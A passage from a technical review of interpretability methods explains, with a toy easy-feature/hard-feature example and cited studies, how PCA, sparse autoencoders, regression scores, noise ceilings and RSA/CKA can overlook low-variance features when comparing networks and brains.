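Cut-offs at this level are common. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) measures how many dimensions a transformer uses during training by counting the components needed to explain a set share of the variance, such as 95 or 98 per cent. In its experiments, the 95 per cent count did track the network's discovery of the low-dimensional subspaces it was using. In the two-feature example, a 95 per cent cut-off gives four dimensions and misses the hard feature, while a 98 per cent cut-off gives five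 and includes it. The count is reliable only if the counted components include everything the network uses, which cannot be established from the count alone.

PCA also requires its directions to be at right angles, whereas the features in a network often correlate or partly overlap, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, points out. Suppose the hard feature lay halfway between u₁ and u₂, still with variance 5. The largest component would then have variance 52.6 and point about 3 degrees away from u₁, and the smallest would have variance 2.4. If researchers remove the smallest component, the original readout for the hard feature follows the sign of the easy one, so it is again right half the time. But the projection onto the largest component now takes four values, roughly ±5.4 and ±8.7, one for each combination of the two features, and a new nonlinear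 decoder could recover the hard feature from them. The result of a truncation test can therefore depend on whether researchers keep the network's own readout or train a new one.

### Where the hard feature appears in trained networks

Lampinen and colleagues applied PCA to the last hidden layer of a network that computed both features accurately. On a plot of the first two components, the inputs form two clusters, one for each value of the easy feature. The hard feature has no clear effect on the plot, so someone relying on the plot alone might conclude that the network computes only the easy feature.

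The researchers then trained networks on the same hard feature together with one, two, three or four easy ones. With one easy feature, the hard feature separated the inputs along the third component, and each additional easy feature moved it down by one component. A single easy feature took up the first two components, although one would have been enough. Lampinen and colleagues found this surprising and did not explain it.

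A separate analysis kept only the leading components of one network's activity and checked the network's outputs. The easy output was still perfect with two components, but the hard output stayed at chance until at least four were kept. This is consistent with the plots, where the hard feature appeared at the third component, because a visible gap between two groups of points leads to a correct output only if the network's existing readout places its boundary in that gap.

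They also did the reverse, removing the leading components and keeping the rest. The easy output now failed after fewer removals than the hard one. The order in which the outputs failed depended on which components held each feature's variance. If variance measured importance, removing the largest components should have damaged both outputs.

If the hard feature kept moving down one component for each easy feature added, it would be at component 102 in a network with a hundred easy features. Lampinen and colleagues expect that in realistic networks, which use tens to thousands of features, easy features would completely hide some important complex ones in a typical PCA plot. This is an extrapolation, because they tested at most four easy features.

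### Does t-SNE do better?

t-SNE is a nonlinear method that arranges points on a plane so that close neighbours in the full activity space stay close together. It gives little weight to large distances. A feature with low variance can therefore still split a group, as long as inputs that agree on the feature are one another's nearest neighbours.

When the networks had few easy features, Lampinen and colleagues' t-SNE plots showed clusters for both the easy features and the hard one. With more easy features, the hard one became difficult to identify. Four easy features with two values each have 16 combinations, and the hard feature divides these into 32, so a viewer may see many separate groups without being able to tell which gaps come from the same feature. The researchers could mark the hard feature in their plots because they had designed it, but they say most of the divisions it causes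 would be difficult to recognise without the markings.

The distances between groups can also mislead. Bayones and colleagues warn that t-SNE and similar methods can distort the geometry of the data, so researchers need to validate what they see in these plots.

### Simplified models and unfamiliar data

A plot that misses a feature matters less if the leading components still predict what the network does. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* by replacing part of a network with a simplified version and comparing the outputs of the original and simplified networks.

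They trained small two-layer transformers on strings of nested brackets, with 20 types of bracket and up to ten levels of nesting. The networks had to predict closing brackets whose opening partner was at least ten positions back. The first layer computes the nesting depth at each position, and the second uses these depths to find the most recent bracket still open. The second layer does this by comparing a vector for the current position, the *query*, with a vector for each position it can attend to, the *key*.

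Friedman and colleagues collected keys and queries from 1,000 training sequences and used singular value decomposition, a close relative of PCA, to find their leading directions. They then projected all keys and queries onto the first few and ran the network again. With only four dimensions, the simplified network made nearly the same predictions as the original on strings whose bracket structure had appeared in training. On new structures, the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified network often gave different answers.

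Even the original network struggled with strings nested more deeply than any in training, getting about 75 per cent right. A version simplified to eight dimensions reproduced many of the original's errors at familiar depths, but at depths 11 and 12 it performed poorly in cases where the original succeeded. The researchers suggest that the simplified vectors capture coarse properties, such as whether the depth is odd or even, but lose finer distinctions that the network needs for new strings.

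Larger transformers trained to complete Java code gave a similar result. The team simplified one attention head at a time. Each layer has several heads, which compute their own keys and queries. The simplified models' predictions matched the original models' more often on Java than on JavaScript, PHP or Go. The gap was largest when the model had to repeat a name from earlier in the code. For one head that appeared to do this copying, keeping 16 of 64 dimensions reduced agreement to 75 per cent on Java and to as little as 61 per cent on another language. Deeper nesting within Java produced no visible gap, perhaps because the surrounding code also gives clues about which bracket comes next.

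Representation bias could explain these failures. If the features needed for unfamiliar data are rare or hard to compute, they have less variance, so truncation removes them first. Friedman and colleagues and the 2024 study of representation bias both raise this possibility, but neither measured how much variance those features had in the simplified networks.

The failures may also have occurred because the directions were calculated from training data alone. No string in that data is deeper than ten, so a distinction between depths 11 and 12 cannot contribute any variance, however strongly the network would represent it. Recalculating the directions with deeper strings included would test this explanation. If the failures disappeared, the choice of data would explain them, but if they remained, low variance would become a more likely cause.

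Variance also cannot explain every mismatch the team found. In another simplification, they made the second layer attend only to the best-matching position, which does not involve choosing components. This version matched the original on familiar and new structures but did slightly better on deeper nesting, so it too would have wrongly predicted how the network behaves on unfamiliar data.

### One component with most of the variance

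Large language models have another source of unequal variance. A few units take extremely large values, called *massive activations*, at a few positions in the text. These values serve as attention sinks, drawing attention to particular positions, and can be largely independent of the input.

In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) measured how much of the variance this effect puts into the first component across ten models. In the middle layer, the share ranges from 70 per cent in Gemma-2-9B to 99.9 per cent in Qwen-2.5-7B. It is about 93 per cent in Pythia-160M, a small language model.

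The first component's share of the variance depends on the layer and on which positions a researcher includes. In Pythia-1.4B, it is 93 to 94 per cent at layers 3 and 12, but only 11 per cent at the final layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, leaving out the first position in each text reduces the share from 97 to 3 per cent. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the share is still 99.7 per cent after the same step.

A dimension count based on variance can therefore fall sharply while the model still carries a great deal of information. In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) counted the components needed to explain 50 to 95 per cent of the variance in many language models. In the middle layers of GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia, a handful of components was enough even for the highest thresholds, and the count rose again only in the last layers. The drop coincided with outlier activations, which reached about 8,000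 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, whereas activations in Llama-3-8B reached 30 to 40.

Li and Subramani also trained linear probes to read a word's inflection, such as whether it is singular or plural. On English text, the probes stayed roughly 90 to 100 per cent accurate across all layers, so the grammatical information was still present when the count fell. Their results for Llama look different from Delisle and Tan's 97 per cent, probably because Li and Subramani measured activity at the word itself, while Llama's extreme values occur mainly at the start of the text.

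The collapse may still have an effect. Li and Subramani report that adding a direction to the activity changed a word's inflection less effectively in strongly compressed layers. They judged success by whether a probe's answer changed and did not test whether the model's own output changed.

Massive activations matter to a model because it depends on attention sinks, but their importance has little to do with the content of the text. A researcher would therefore be wrong to treat the first component as the main thing the model represents about a sentence.

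### Signals that researchers find with labels

Researchers have found several signals in language models by looking for a property they already knew about, rather than by examining the largest principal components. In *Fresh in Memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) trained Llama-3.2-1B on six sets of facts about famous people, one set after another. They replaced the people's names with random strings so that the model could not use information about them from earlier training.

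They then asked the model new questions about these people and averaged its activity for each of the six sets. When projected onto a suitable plane, the six averages lay on a straight line in the order the model had been trained on the sets. A linear probe could distinguish people in the first set from people in the last with over 90 per cent accuracy, including people who were not in the probe's training data.

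Averaging produces the clear line. In the researchers' plots, the distributions of activity for individual questions overlap substantially, which suggests that training order explains only a modest part of the variation along the directions shown. The researchers found the main axis by subtracting the last set's average from the first set's, which required knowing the training order. PCA does not use such labels, so it would show this signal prominently only if the signal had high variance.

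Low variance does not show that a signal is important either. After the model had trained for 30 more passes through all six sets mixed together, probes could still distinguish the first set from the last with about 63 per cent accuracy, although the order no longer helped with the task. Krasheninnikov and colleagues suggest that nothing in training may cause the model to erase a harmless distinction. However, the model can learn to use the signal. After further training to report when it had learned about a person, it was right about 80 per cent of the time for new people.

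Li, Bai and colleagues (2026) directly compare PCA and probes in *Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models*. They wrote pairs of prompts that asked the same question but framed it differently. In one pair, one prompt presented the question as a scored test and the other as a casual query from a friend. Other pairs varied the intended audience or the stakes. They wrote 200 pairs for each of six kinds of difference.

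For each kind of framing, the researchers subtracted the average activity under one framing from the average under the other. The first principal component of these differences explained 68 to 97 per cent of the variance. They interpret it as a shared signal that somebody has modified the prompt. Linear probes trained separately for each kind of framing instead gave six nearly perpendicular directions.

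This near-orthogonality alone is weak evidence for six separate signals, since even random directions are almost perpendicular in a space with thousands of dimensions. Interventions provide better evidence. In the largest model tested, moving the activity along four of the six directions measurably changed the answers. The direction for the intended audience had almost no effect, although probes could identify the audience almost perfectly in the larger Qwen models. Probes could therefore detect differences between the framings that PCA had hidden, but could not show which of them the model used.

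### Do sparse autoencoders avoid the problem?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) describes each activity pattern as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Unlike principal components, these directions need not be orthogonal, and different inputs can use different ones. But training usually minimises the squared distance between the original pattern and its reconstruction. Lampinen and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that this favours features with high variance, although they did not test any SAEs.

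In the two-feature example, leaving out the easy feature adds 50 to the average squared error, while leaving out the hard one adds 5. Some SAEs are also trained with a penalty of λ per unit of weight. For a feature of size a, the weight w that minimises (a − w)² + λw is a − λ/2, or zero if that is negative. With λ = 6, the easy feature has size √50 ≈ 7.1 and gets a weight of about 4.1. The hard one has size √5 ≈ 2.2 and gets a weight of zero.

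Other SAEs, called TopK, limit how many directions can be active at once. Suppose the limit is four, the dictionary contains all five directions with both signs, and the ignored quantities follow a normal distribution. The best choice is to leave out the smallest term for each input. The hard feature's term is the smallest only if 15z² is greater than 5 for all three ignored quantities, which happens for about 18 per cent of inputs. The SAE therefore keeps the hard feature for the other 82 per cent, whereas PCA with four components always loses it. This advantage depends on the SAE having learned a direction for the hard feature.

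Squared-error training with limited capacity can drop features. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) shows this in a toy network that passed 32 features through eight units. Each feature's squared error was weighted 10 per cent less than the previous one's. The network represented the first 22 features well and dropped the last ten, all of which had less than a tenth of the first feature's weight. The network was not an SAE and the error weights were chosen by hand, but multiplying a feature's squared error by a factor has a similar effect to changing the feature's variance.

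*Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) notes that, in language models, the top components hold so much variance that one might expect SAEs to use many directions to represent them. Delisle and Tan report that the study found pairs of opposing directions aligned with the first component in a published set of SAEs. In their own experiments on inputs with massive activations, SAEs for three models used about 63 of their 64 active directions for features at least partly aligned with the first component.

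The same component also inflates the standard score for SAEs. Let w₁ be the first component's share of the variance. Since the SAEs reconstructed this component almost perfectly, nearly all their error lay elsewhere, and

unexplained share outside the first component ≈ total unexplained share / (1 − w₁).

For Qwen-2.5-7B, the SAEs explained 99.96 per cent of the total variance but left 33 per cent of the variance outside the first principal component unexplained. The two figures differ so much because the variance outside that component, 1 − w₁, is only about 1/890 of the total.

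Delisle and Tan also ranked SAE features by how much the language model's predictions worsened when they set each feature to zero. In the five worst-affected models, an average of 43.5 to 48 of the top 50 features had no match in an SAE trained from a different random start, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 randomly chosen features. This happens because a TopK SAE can build the first component from many different sets of directions whose other parts cancel out. Removing one direction disrupts the cancellation and causes a large error, so the direction looks important even though another training run would not produce it.

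When the researchers removed the first component before training and added it back afterwards, 73 to 99.5 per cent of the top features recurred in the models that had shown this problem. Error outside the first component fell by 33.9 per cent in Qwen-2.5-7B, but by only 0.8 to 4.9 per cent in the other models tested. So the first component seriously distorts scores and rankings, but the evidence that it makes SAEs lose other information is weaker outside Qwen. The experiments did not check whether the SAEs missed particular features the models were known to use.

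The problem is small in several published SAEs. For Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and OpenAI's GPT-2 SAEs, the unexplained share outside the first component was 1.02 to 1.05 times the total unexplained share. OpenAI's SAEs rescale each activity pattern before processing it, which limits the influence of extreme values. When researchers used SAE features to classify text, the correction changed average accuracy by less than one percentage point in every model.

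The first component mattered more when Delisle and Tan used SAE features to change a model's behaviour. They selected features from the 50 ranked highest and altered them to switch the model's preference between "is" and "are". With the original ranking, this never succeeded in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B or Qwen-2.5-7B. Excluding features aligned with the first component raised the success rates to 9.0, 31.9 and 4.2 per cent respectively. In Gemma-2-2B, where the first component is less dominant, the rate was 64 to 65 per cent with or without this exclusion.

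Even so, SAEs generally improve on PCA. With 64 active directions, Delisle and Tan's standard SAEs reconstructed the activity outside the first component better than 64 principal components, though the SAEs still left 12 to 33 per cent of that activity's variance unexplained. *Understanding AI from the Inside* reports that in recent benchmarks PCA did worse than SAEs and most other methods at detecting concepts and steering models. PCA can beat SAEs at some tasks that involve locating a concept within a network, but it generally does worse than simple supervised methods, which need labelled examples of the concept.

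## What does a regression score say about shared computation?

Regression starts from features or a second system that the researcher has chosen, so, unlike in PCA, a weak signal does not drop out just because others are larger. The signal's size can still determine how much it counts, depending on whether the regression predicts the signal or uses it as a predictor.

### Encoding and decoding

Ordinary regression looks for the weights W that predict Y from X with the smallest squared error. Wu and Pillow give the solution:

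W = (XᵀX)⁻¹XᵀY.

Each row of X and Y corresponds to one input. XᵀX contains the variances and covariances of the predictors, and multiplying by its inverse cancels the predictors' scale. Nothing in the formula cancels the scale of Y.

In decoding, the activity is the predictor, X. For the hard feature in the two-feature example, the covariance between the feature and the activity is √5 along u₂. Dividing by the activity's variance in that direction, which is 5, gives a weight of 1/√5, the same as in the system's own readout. The same holds for the easy feature, so decoding recovers both with an R² of 1. In encoding, the activity is the target, Y, and the scores are the features' shares of its variance, 0.50 for the easy feature and 0.05 for the hard one.

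Comparisons between brains and AI models usually predict the brain's activity from the model's, so the brain's variances determine the score. Let the two-feature representation stand for the brain, and score four models by the share of its variance that they predict:

| What the model's activity contains | Outputs it can support | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Everything except the hard feature | easy | 0.95 |
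| Both features and nothing else | easy and hard | 0.55 |
| The easy feature alone | easy | 0.50 |
| Everything except the easy feature | hard | 0.50 |

The model with the best score lacks one of the brain's two functions. The only model with both functions gets a score of 0.55, because 45 per cent of the variance lies in directions that don't affect the output. The last two models have the same score but no function in common.

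The score also depends on which system predicts the other. The model with only the easy feature predicts half of the brain's variance, but the brain predicts all of the model's variance.

Researchers who study how brain areas communicate often limit the number of dimensions a regression can use. Reduced-rank regression, as Wu and Pillow describe it, calculates the ordinary prediction, runs PCA on it and keeps the leading components. When one copy of the two-feature representation is used to predict another, the prediction's five principal components have variances of 50, 15, 15, 15 and 5. A four-dimensional fit scores 0.95 even though it drops the last component, which is the only one that carries the hard feature.

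### Ridge regression favours strong predictors

Decoding is insensitive to variance only if the weights can be as large as necessary, and in practice researchers often have to limit their size. In *System Identification of Neural Systems*, Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023) reduced each model's activity to 6,862 predictors but had only about 3,000 images. With more predictors than images, ordinary regression can fit the training data perfectly in infinitely many ways, most of which fail on new images.

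*Ridge regression* deals with this by charging for large weights. For a single predictor x and target y, it minimises

E(y − wx)² + λw².

Suppose the target is a feature f with variance 1, and the activity carries it as x = √v·f. The best weight is √v/(v + λ), so the prediction is f multiplied by v/(v + λ). The part of f that it misses is λ/(v + λ), which gives

R² = 1 − (λ/(v + λ))².

The directions in the two-feature example are independent and at right angles, so the penalty acts on each of them separately:

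| λ | Easy feature (v = 50) | Hard feature (v = 5) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.75 |
| 50 | 0.75 | 0.17 |

The values of λ here assume that the loss uses the average squared error. If a program sums the squared error over n inputs instead, λ must be n times as large to have the same effect.

This shrinkage lowers some scores but not others. A prediction of half of *h* still has the same sign as *h* and correlates with it perfectly, so neither classification accuracy nor correlation falls. Correlation does fall when the target mixes features. For a neuron that responds equally strongly to *e* and *h*, ridge regression with λ = 5 predicts a response proportional to 0.91·e + 0.50·h. That prediction has a correlation of 0.96 with the real response, although it weights the easy feature almost twice as strongly as the hard one.

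The penalty also reduces how much the score drops when the hard feature is missing. With λ = 5, an exact copy of the two-feature representation predicts the original with a score of 0.955, and a copy without the hard feature scores 0.918. This is a drop of 3.7 points, compared with 5 points without the penalty.

Researchers usually choose λ by testing several values on held-out data. If the data are plentiful and free of noise, the best value is close to zero and the bias towards strong predictors almost disappears. Noise causes the same bias even without a penalty. If each direction carried Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, ordinary decoding would reach an R² of 50/51 ≈ 0.98 for the easy feature and 5/6 ≈ 0.83 for the hard one. In a paragraph added to the 2026 journal version of their perspective, Lampinen and colleagues conclude that decoding sometimes avoids part of the bias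 but rarely all of it. They also note that training nonlinear decoders can favour strong signals.

### Does it help to rescale the units?

Dividing each unit's activity by its standard deviation gives every unit the same variance, which corrects the imbalance if each feature has a unit to itself. In the two-feature example, five such units would each have a fifth of the variance after rescaling, and a model without the hard feature would score 0.80 instead of 0.95.

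The same five directions can instead be spread over eight units, so that each direction is a pattern of pluses and minuses of equal size and the five patterns are at right angles to one another. Every unit then has a variance of 100/8 = 12.5, with 50 per cent from the easy feature and 5 per cent from the hard one. Because the units already have equal variance, rescaling multiplies them all by the same number and leaves these proportions unchanged. The model without the hard feature still scores 0.95 on every unit.

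Trained networks appear closer to the mixed case. In the run that Lampinen and colleagues examined unit by unit, most units that carried the hard feature varied more with the easy feature than with the hard one.

When each feature has its own unit, summarising the results by the median causes a different problem. Han and colleagues, following common practice, calculated a correlation for every target unit and took the median as the score. A model that lacks the hard feature would still predict four out of five units perfectly, so its median would be 1. Lampinen and colleagues found that harder features are concentrated in fewer units, so a median could completely hide that a model lacks them.

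### What the noise ceiling leaves out

When researchers estimate a noise ceiling by predicting one subject's activity from another's, they treat any activity they can't predict this way as noise.

Suppose two subjects' activity has the same variances as the two-feature representation, but they share only the easy direction. Neither subject's activity predicts the rest of the other's, so the ceiling is 0.50. A model with only the easy feature also scores 0.50, and a researcher would report that it explains 100 per cent of the explainable variance. Yet both subjects may compute the hard feature, using intermediate steps that no linear map can translate from one subject to the other.

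The example is somewhat extreme. If each subject's recorded area contained the finished value of *h* along some direction, ordinary regression would recover it, and the ceiling would rise to 0.55. Even then, the model with only the easy feature would score 0.50, which is 91 per cent of the ceiling.

Researchers can also estimate a ceiling within one subject by presenting the same stimuli several times and measuring how much of the response repeats. In the noise-free example that ceiling is 1, so the easy-only model's score of 0.50 correctly shows that the model is incomplete. But this ceiling includes every stable quirk of one person's brain. Researchers who want a model of human vision in general can reasonably not expect it to predict those quirks, and this is the main argument for comparing subjects with each other. However, that comparison can't separate a quirk from a necessary computation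 that each brain carries out in its own way.

Tuckute, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *A two-dimensional space of linguistic representations shared across individuals*, measured how large the difference between the two ceilings can be. Eight people listened to 200 varied sentences, three times each, in a high-resolution brain scanner. The researchers used the repetitions to separate stable responses from noise, then extracted principal components from the stable activity in language areas. To find which components people share, they derived components from seven participants and used them to predict the eighth participant's responses.

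Prediction was best with two components, which explained 11.9 per cent of the variance in the held-out person's voxels. The within-subject ceiling was 41.2 per cent, so the two components accounted for 29 per cent of the predictable variance. A separate calculation from the sizes of the components gave 34 per cent. By either estimate, about two thirds of each person's repeatable response to sentences did not carry over to other people.

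Both shared components are easy to interpret. One follows how hard a sentence is to process, and correlates at −0.70 with people's ratings of how often they would encounter such a sentence. The other follows how abstract the meaning is. Tuckute and colleagues state that these two dimensions cannot be sufficient for understanding language. "My skin feels like melting wax" and "Water drips from the exhaust pipe" score similarly on both, even though their meanings are very different.

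Lampinen and colleagues use this study to support their argument about noise ceilings. A model could match the between-subject ceiling by tracking difficulty and abstractness while missing everything that distinguishes the wax from the water. The study shows that a between-subject ceiling can leave out most of the repeatable signal, but it doesn't show how much of that omitted signal contributes to comprehension, since some of it may have nothing to do with the task.

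Two shared components may also be an underestimate. The researchers added components in order of variance, so a weak component that everyone shares would enter the regression only after many strong ones that people don't share. With only 200 sentences, those extra predictors could reduce accuracy more than the weak component improves it. The two-component result held up under different ways of choosing voxels and estimating components, but these checks also added components in order of variance.

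Results for vision look different. Lampinen and colleagues cite Gauthaman, Ménard and Bonner, who found thousands of components in human visual responses, both within and across individuals. The variance of these components fell off gradually, following a power law.

### Very different networks predict the brain about equally well

In *A large-scale examination of inductive biases shaping high-level visual representation*, Conwell, Prince and colleagues (2024) used regression scores to test how closely 224 artificial networks resemble the visual system, using brain scans of people looking at pictures. They chose models that let them vary one property at a time, such as the architecture, training objective or training images.

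According to the preprint *Large Scale Benchmarking of Diverse Artificial Vision Models*, convolutional networks and transformers predicted brain activity almost equally well when other factors were held constant. Networks trained on images alone and networks trained to match images with text also performed almost equally well. The choice of training images had the largest and most consistent effect.

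Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the scores may be similar because the representations of all these networks are dominated by the simplest or most common features, which a network learns under any training objective. In terms of the example, every model would get the 50 points for the easy feature, and the models would differ mainly in features worth a few points each. This is a conjecture, since Conwell and colleagues did not sort features by difficulty and Lampinen and colleagues did not test the idea on brain data.

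*Universal dimensions of visual representation* (Chen and Bonner, 2025) is the closest test so far. It measured how widely each of hundreds of thousands of dimensions recurs across networks with different architectures, tasks and training data. The dimensions that recurred most widely also best matched human brain activity. Reducing a network to fewer than ten of its most widely recurring dimensions hardly changed its similarity to the brain.

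This supports one half of the conjecture, that a small common core produces most of the agreement. Together with the thousands of components that Gauthaman and colleagues found, it also suggests that the score barely depends on most of what the visual system reliably represents. However, Chen and Bonner measured representational similarity, so the result may not hold exactly for regression. They also sorted dimensions by how universal they are, and a dimension could be universal because every good visual system needs it, even if it is hard to compute. A direct test would measure how hard the shared dimensions are to compute, remove the easy ones from both model and brain representations, and check whether the architectures still get similar scores.

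An older result also fits the conjecture. Xu and Vaziri-Pashkam (2021), in *Limits to visual representational correspondence*, compared 14 convolutional networks with human brain scans, again using representational similarity. Some networks fully captured the lower-level representation of real-world objects, but none fully captured the higher-level one, and the pattern was similar across architectures and training methods. The networks might share these successes and failures because they all rely on the same strong features, or because they all lack the same thing for some other reason.

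There are at least two rival explanations for the similar scores. One comes from Conwell and colleagues, who point out that many models predict the brain equally well although their representations clearly differ. They suspect that the standard linking methods "may be too flexible". A regression with thousands of adjustable weights per voxel can produce much the same prediction from different features. If this explanation is right, the models need not share dominant features, as long as some weighted combination of each model's features predicts the voxel's response.

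The other explanation is that the networks do converge, a possibility Lampinen and colleagues raise. Efficient computation, the demands of the task and the dynamics of learning may restrict which representations a system can develop. The large effect of training images fits this view, since networks trained on similar images would arrive at similar solutions. This effect also fits the conjecture, because common features gain variance.

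### Can a regression score identify a known system?

Nobody knows which model computes the way a brain does, so Han and colleagues replaced the brain with artificial networks. They began by scoring various models on macaque recordings with Brain-Score, a public benchmark that ranks models by how well they predict neural responses. In three of the four visual areas tested (V2, V4 and IT), the scores of very different architectures had a standard deviation below 0.03. In V1, the first visual area of the cortex, networks built to imitate its known properties scored clearly better than the rest.

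They then used each of six architectures in turn as the target, including convolutional networks, a transformer and a recurrent network. The candidates included the correct architecture, usually trained from a different random start. The conditions were much better than in a real experiment, with no measurement noise and 3,000 recorded units per layer.

The correct architecture had the highest score for most layers, but a wrong one scored highest for several layers of three targets. A researcher who had recorded from some layers of ResNet18, which has no recurrent connections, would have concluded that it most resembled CORnet-S, which has them. In other layers, the correct network scored highest, but its lead was not statistically reliable.

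Neuroscientists have drawn such conclusions. Han and colleagues cite one study in which researchers argued for recurrent connections in the visual system partly because recurrent networks predicted its activity better. In another, researchers took the high scores of purely feedforward networks as a sign that feedforward connections matter. Han and colleagues also mention a model of face recognition that best predicted neurons in IT, although its operations have no apparent biological counterpart.

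The absolute level of a regression score is also an unreliable guide to shared computation. AlexNet, a convolutional network from 2012, predicted the macaque recordings as well as it predicted another AlexNet, or slightly better. The visual cortex is not an AlexNet, so a model can score as high as the correct architecture would without having that architecture.

These results concern architecture, and the networks had all learned to classify the same photographs. Two networks with different architectures may therefore compute largely the same features. If they do, mistaking one for the other is an error about the algorithm or implementation, and it does not settle whether regression scores reflect shared computation. The experiments did not test whether a score drops when a model lacks a feature that the target uses.

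Kamitani (2026), in *Beyond Object-Level Alignment*, tested this in a small simulation. The simulated brain represented five independent factors: an object's horizontal position, vertical position, size, angle and colour. One model kept only the two position factors and another kept only the other three, so the models shared no factors.

| Model | Encoding correlation | Decoding correlation |
|---|---|---|
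| All five factors | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Position only | 0.55 | 0.84 |
| Size, angle and colour only | 0.71 | 0.90 |
| No factor structure | −0.01 | −0.01 |

The encoding score showed that the two partial models were incomplete, but we can't tell from either score which factors are missing. A third measure, the strongest correlation between any weighted sum of the brain's activity and any weighted sum of the model's, was 0.99 for all three models that kept at least some factors.

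The five factors had equal variance in this simulation, so representation bias did not affect the scores. Even when all features count equally, a single score doesn't show which ones are missing. With unequal features, the encoding score would also fail to show that anything important is missing, as with the model that scores 0.95 in the two-feature example.

### What regression benchmarks do well

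A regression score has advantages over an impression from a few plots, which is often the alternative to a benchmark. The score comes from held-out data, so a model cannot score well by memorising the recordings. It can also show that a model fails, as it did for the model without factor structure in Kamitani's simulation.

Zada, Nastase and colleagues (2025), in *Brains and language models converge on a shared conceptual space*, scanned native speakers of three languages while they heard the same story. A regression fitted to predict one group's brain activity from a language model's activity also predicted the brain activity of people who heard the story in another language. The sounds and grammar differed between the groups, so a regression that captured only those would have failed. The result doesn't show how many dimensions of meaning the groups share. Two broad ones, like those Tuckute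 and colleagues found, might be enough for some transfer between languages.

Benchmarks can also detect differences between models when these are large enough. They distinguished the V1 models with built-in biological properties and showed the effect of training images across 224 networks. Han and colleagues identified the target better in deeper layers and with more realistic images. Identification was worst with the texture and noise images used to score models of V1 and V2, even for early layers. That set had only 135 images, compared with about 3,000 in each of the others, so its size may explain part of the difference.

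Lampinen and colleagues stress that the easy feature in their networks plays a causal role in what the networks do, so two systems that share it do share part of their computation. A high score is therefore evidence that a model contains the features behind most of the activity. To conclude that it also has the remaining functions, researchers need to test for each of them specifically.

Low regression scores can also mislead, because two codes that compute the same function may predict each other poorly. The two XOR codes described earlier each predict only a third of the other's variance, although both compute XOR without error.

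## When does representational similarity analysis mislead?

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares two tables of distances between stimuli. Unlike regression, it has no adjustable weights that can amplify a weak predictor, so each signal affects the score according to its size in the recording. The calculation then widens the gap between large and small signals.

### From variances to distances

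The two directions that determine the output are enough to demonstrate this. Without the three ignored directions, the two-feature representation is

r = √50·e·u₁ + √5·h·u₂.

Suppose a researcher presents many random stimuli, with the four combinations of *e* and *h* equally common. The squared Euclidean distance between the representations of stimuli i and j is

d_ij = 50·(e_i − e_j)² + 5·(h_i − h_j)².

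Each feature is either −1 or +1, so its squared difference is 0 if the two stimuli share the value and 4 if they don't. A difference in the easy feature adds 200 to the distance, and a difference in the hard feature adds 20. The table compares this system with one with only the easy feature, one with only the hard feature, and one with the variances swapped, so that the easy feature has variance 5 and the hard one 50.

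| The two stimuli differ in | Two-feature system | Easy only | Hard only | Swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither feature | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| the hard feature | 20 | 0 | 20 | 200 |
| the easy feature | 200 | 200 | 0 | 20 |
| both features | 220 | 200 | 20 | 220 |

Each row covers about a quarter of all pairs. The RSA score is the correlation between two columns, so it depends on how much the distances vary from pair to pair. In the two-feature system, the easy feature contributes 0 for half the pairs and 200 for the other half, which gives a standard deviation of 100 and a variance of 10,000. The hard feature contributes 0 or 20, which gives a standard deviation of 10 and a variance of 100. A tenfold difference in the variance of the activity therefore becomes a hundredfold difference in the variance of the distances, because each feature's contribution to the squared distance is proportional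 to its variance, and the variance of that contribution is proportional to the square of the feature's variance.

The two contributions are independent, so the total variance of the distances is 10,100. The correlations with the other three systems are

- easy only: 10,000 / (√10,100 · 100) = 50/√(50² + 5²) ≈ 0.995
- hard only: 100 / (√10,100 · 10) = 5/√(50² + 5²) ≈ 0.10
- swapped: (1,000 + 1,000) / 10,100 ≈ 0.20.

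The swapped system computes exactly the same two features as the original but has an RSA score of 0.20, while the system with only the easy feature scores 0.995. Losing the hard feature therefore lowers the RSA score by only half a per cent, whereas it would lower the score of an encoding regression on the same two directions by 5/55, or about 9 per cent.

A full swap is an extreme case, since no experiment described so far produced a network with a tenfold advantage for the hard feature. But milder differences are enough to reverse the ranking. For two systems that give the easy and hard features variances of (a, b) and (c, d), the score is

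(ac + bd) / (√(a² + b²) · √(c² + d²)).

When a system gives both features equal variance, its similarity score against the original is 0.77. If the hard feature has more than about a fifth of the easy feature's variance, a system scores lower than the one without the hard feature.

### Does the choice of measure matter?

Linear centered kernel alignment (CKA) gives the same figures. For each pair of stimuli it takes the inner product of the centred patterns, which in the example is

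K_ij = 50·e_i·e_j + 5·h_i·h_j.

With L_ij for the inner products in the other system, the score is

CKA = Σ K_ij·L_ij / √(Σ K_ij² · Σ L_ij²),

where the sums run over all i and j. The products of easy and hard terms add up to zero because the features are independent and balanced. What remains is the formula above, so the three scores are again 0.995, 0.10 and 0.20.

Researchers often use cosine distance, which depends only on the angle between two patterns, not their length. It doesn't correct for unequal variance in the example, because every pattern has the same length, √55. The cosine distance is therefore the squared Euclidean distance divided by 110, and dividing all distances by a constant doesn't change a correlation.

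Other choices soften the distortion:

| Method | Easy only | Hard only | Swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared Euclidean or cosine distance, Pearson correlation | 0.995 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Ordinary Euclidean distance, Pearson correlation | 0.97 | 0.20 | 0.42 |
| Any of these distances, rank correlation | 0.89 | 0.45 | 0.80 |

Rank correlation uses only the order of the distances, so a twofold imbalance would give the same scores as a tenfold one. Even so, the system without the hard feature still scores higher than the swapped system, which has both features.

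### Two codes for XOR with opposite matrices

Unequal variance is one reason why systems with the same function can score poorly. Nonlinear features provide another, because a network can compute them through different intermediate steps. The two XOR codes from earlier show how large the effect can be. One code has a unit for OR and a unit for AND, and the other has a unit for "X and not Y" and a unit for "Y and not X". The squared distances between the four inputs are:

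| Pair of inputs | OR, AND | X and not Y, Y and not X |
|---|---|---|
| 00 and 01 | 1 | 1 |
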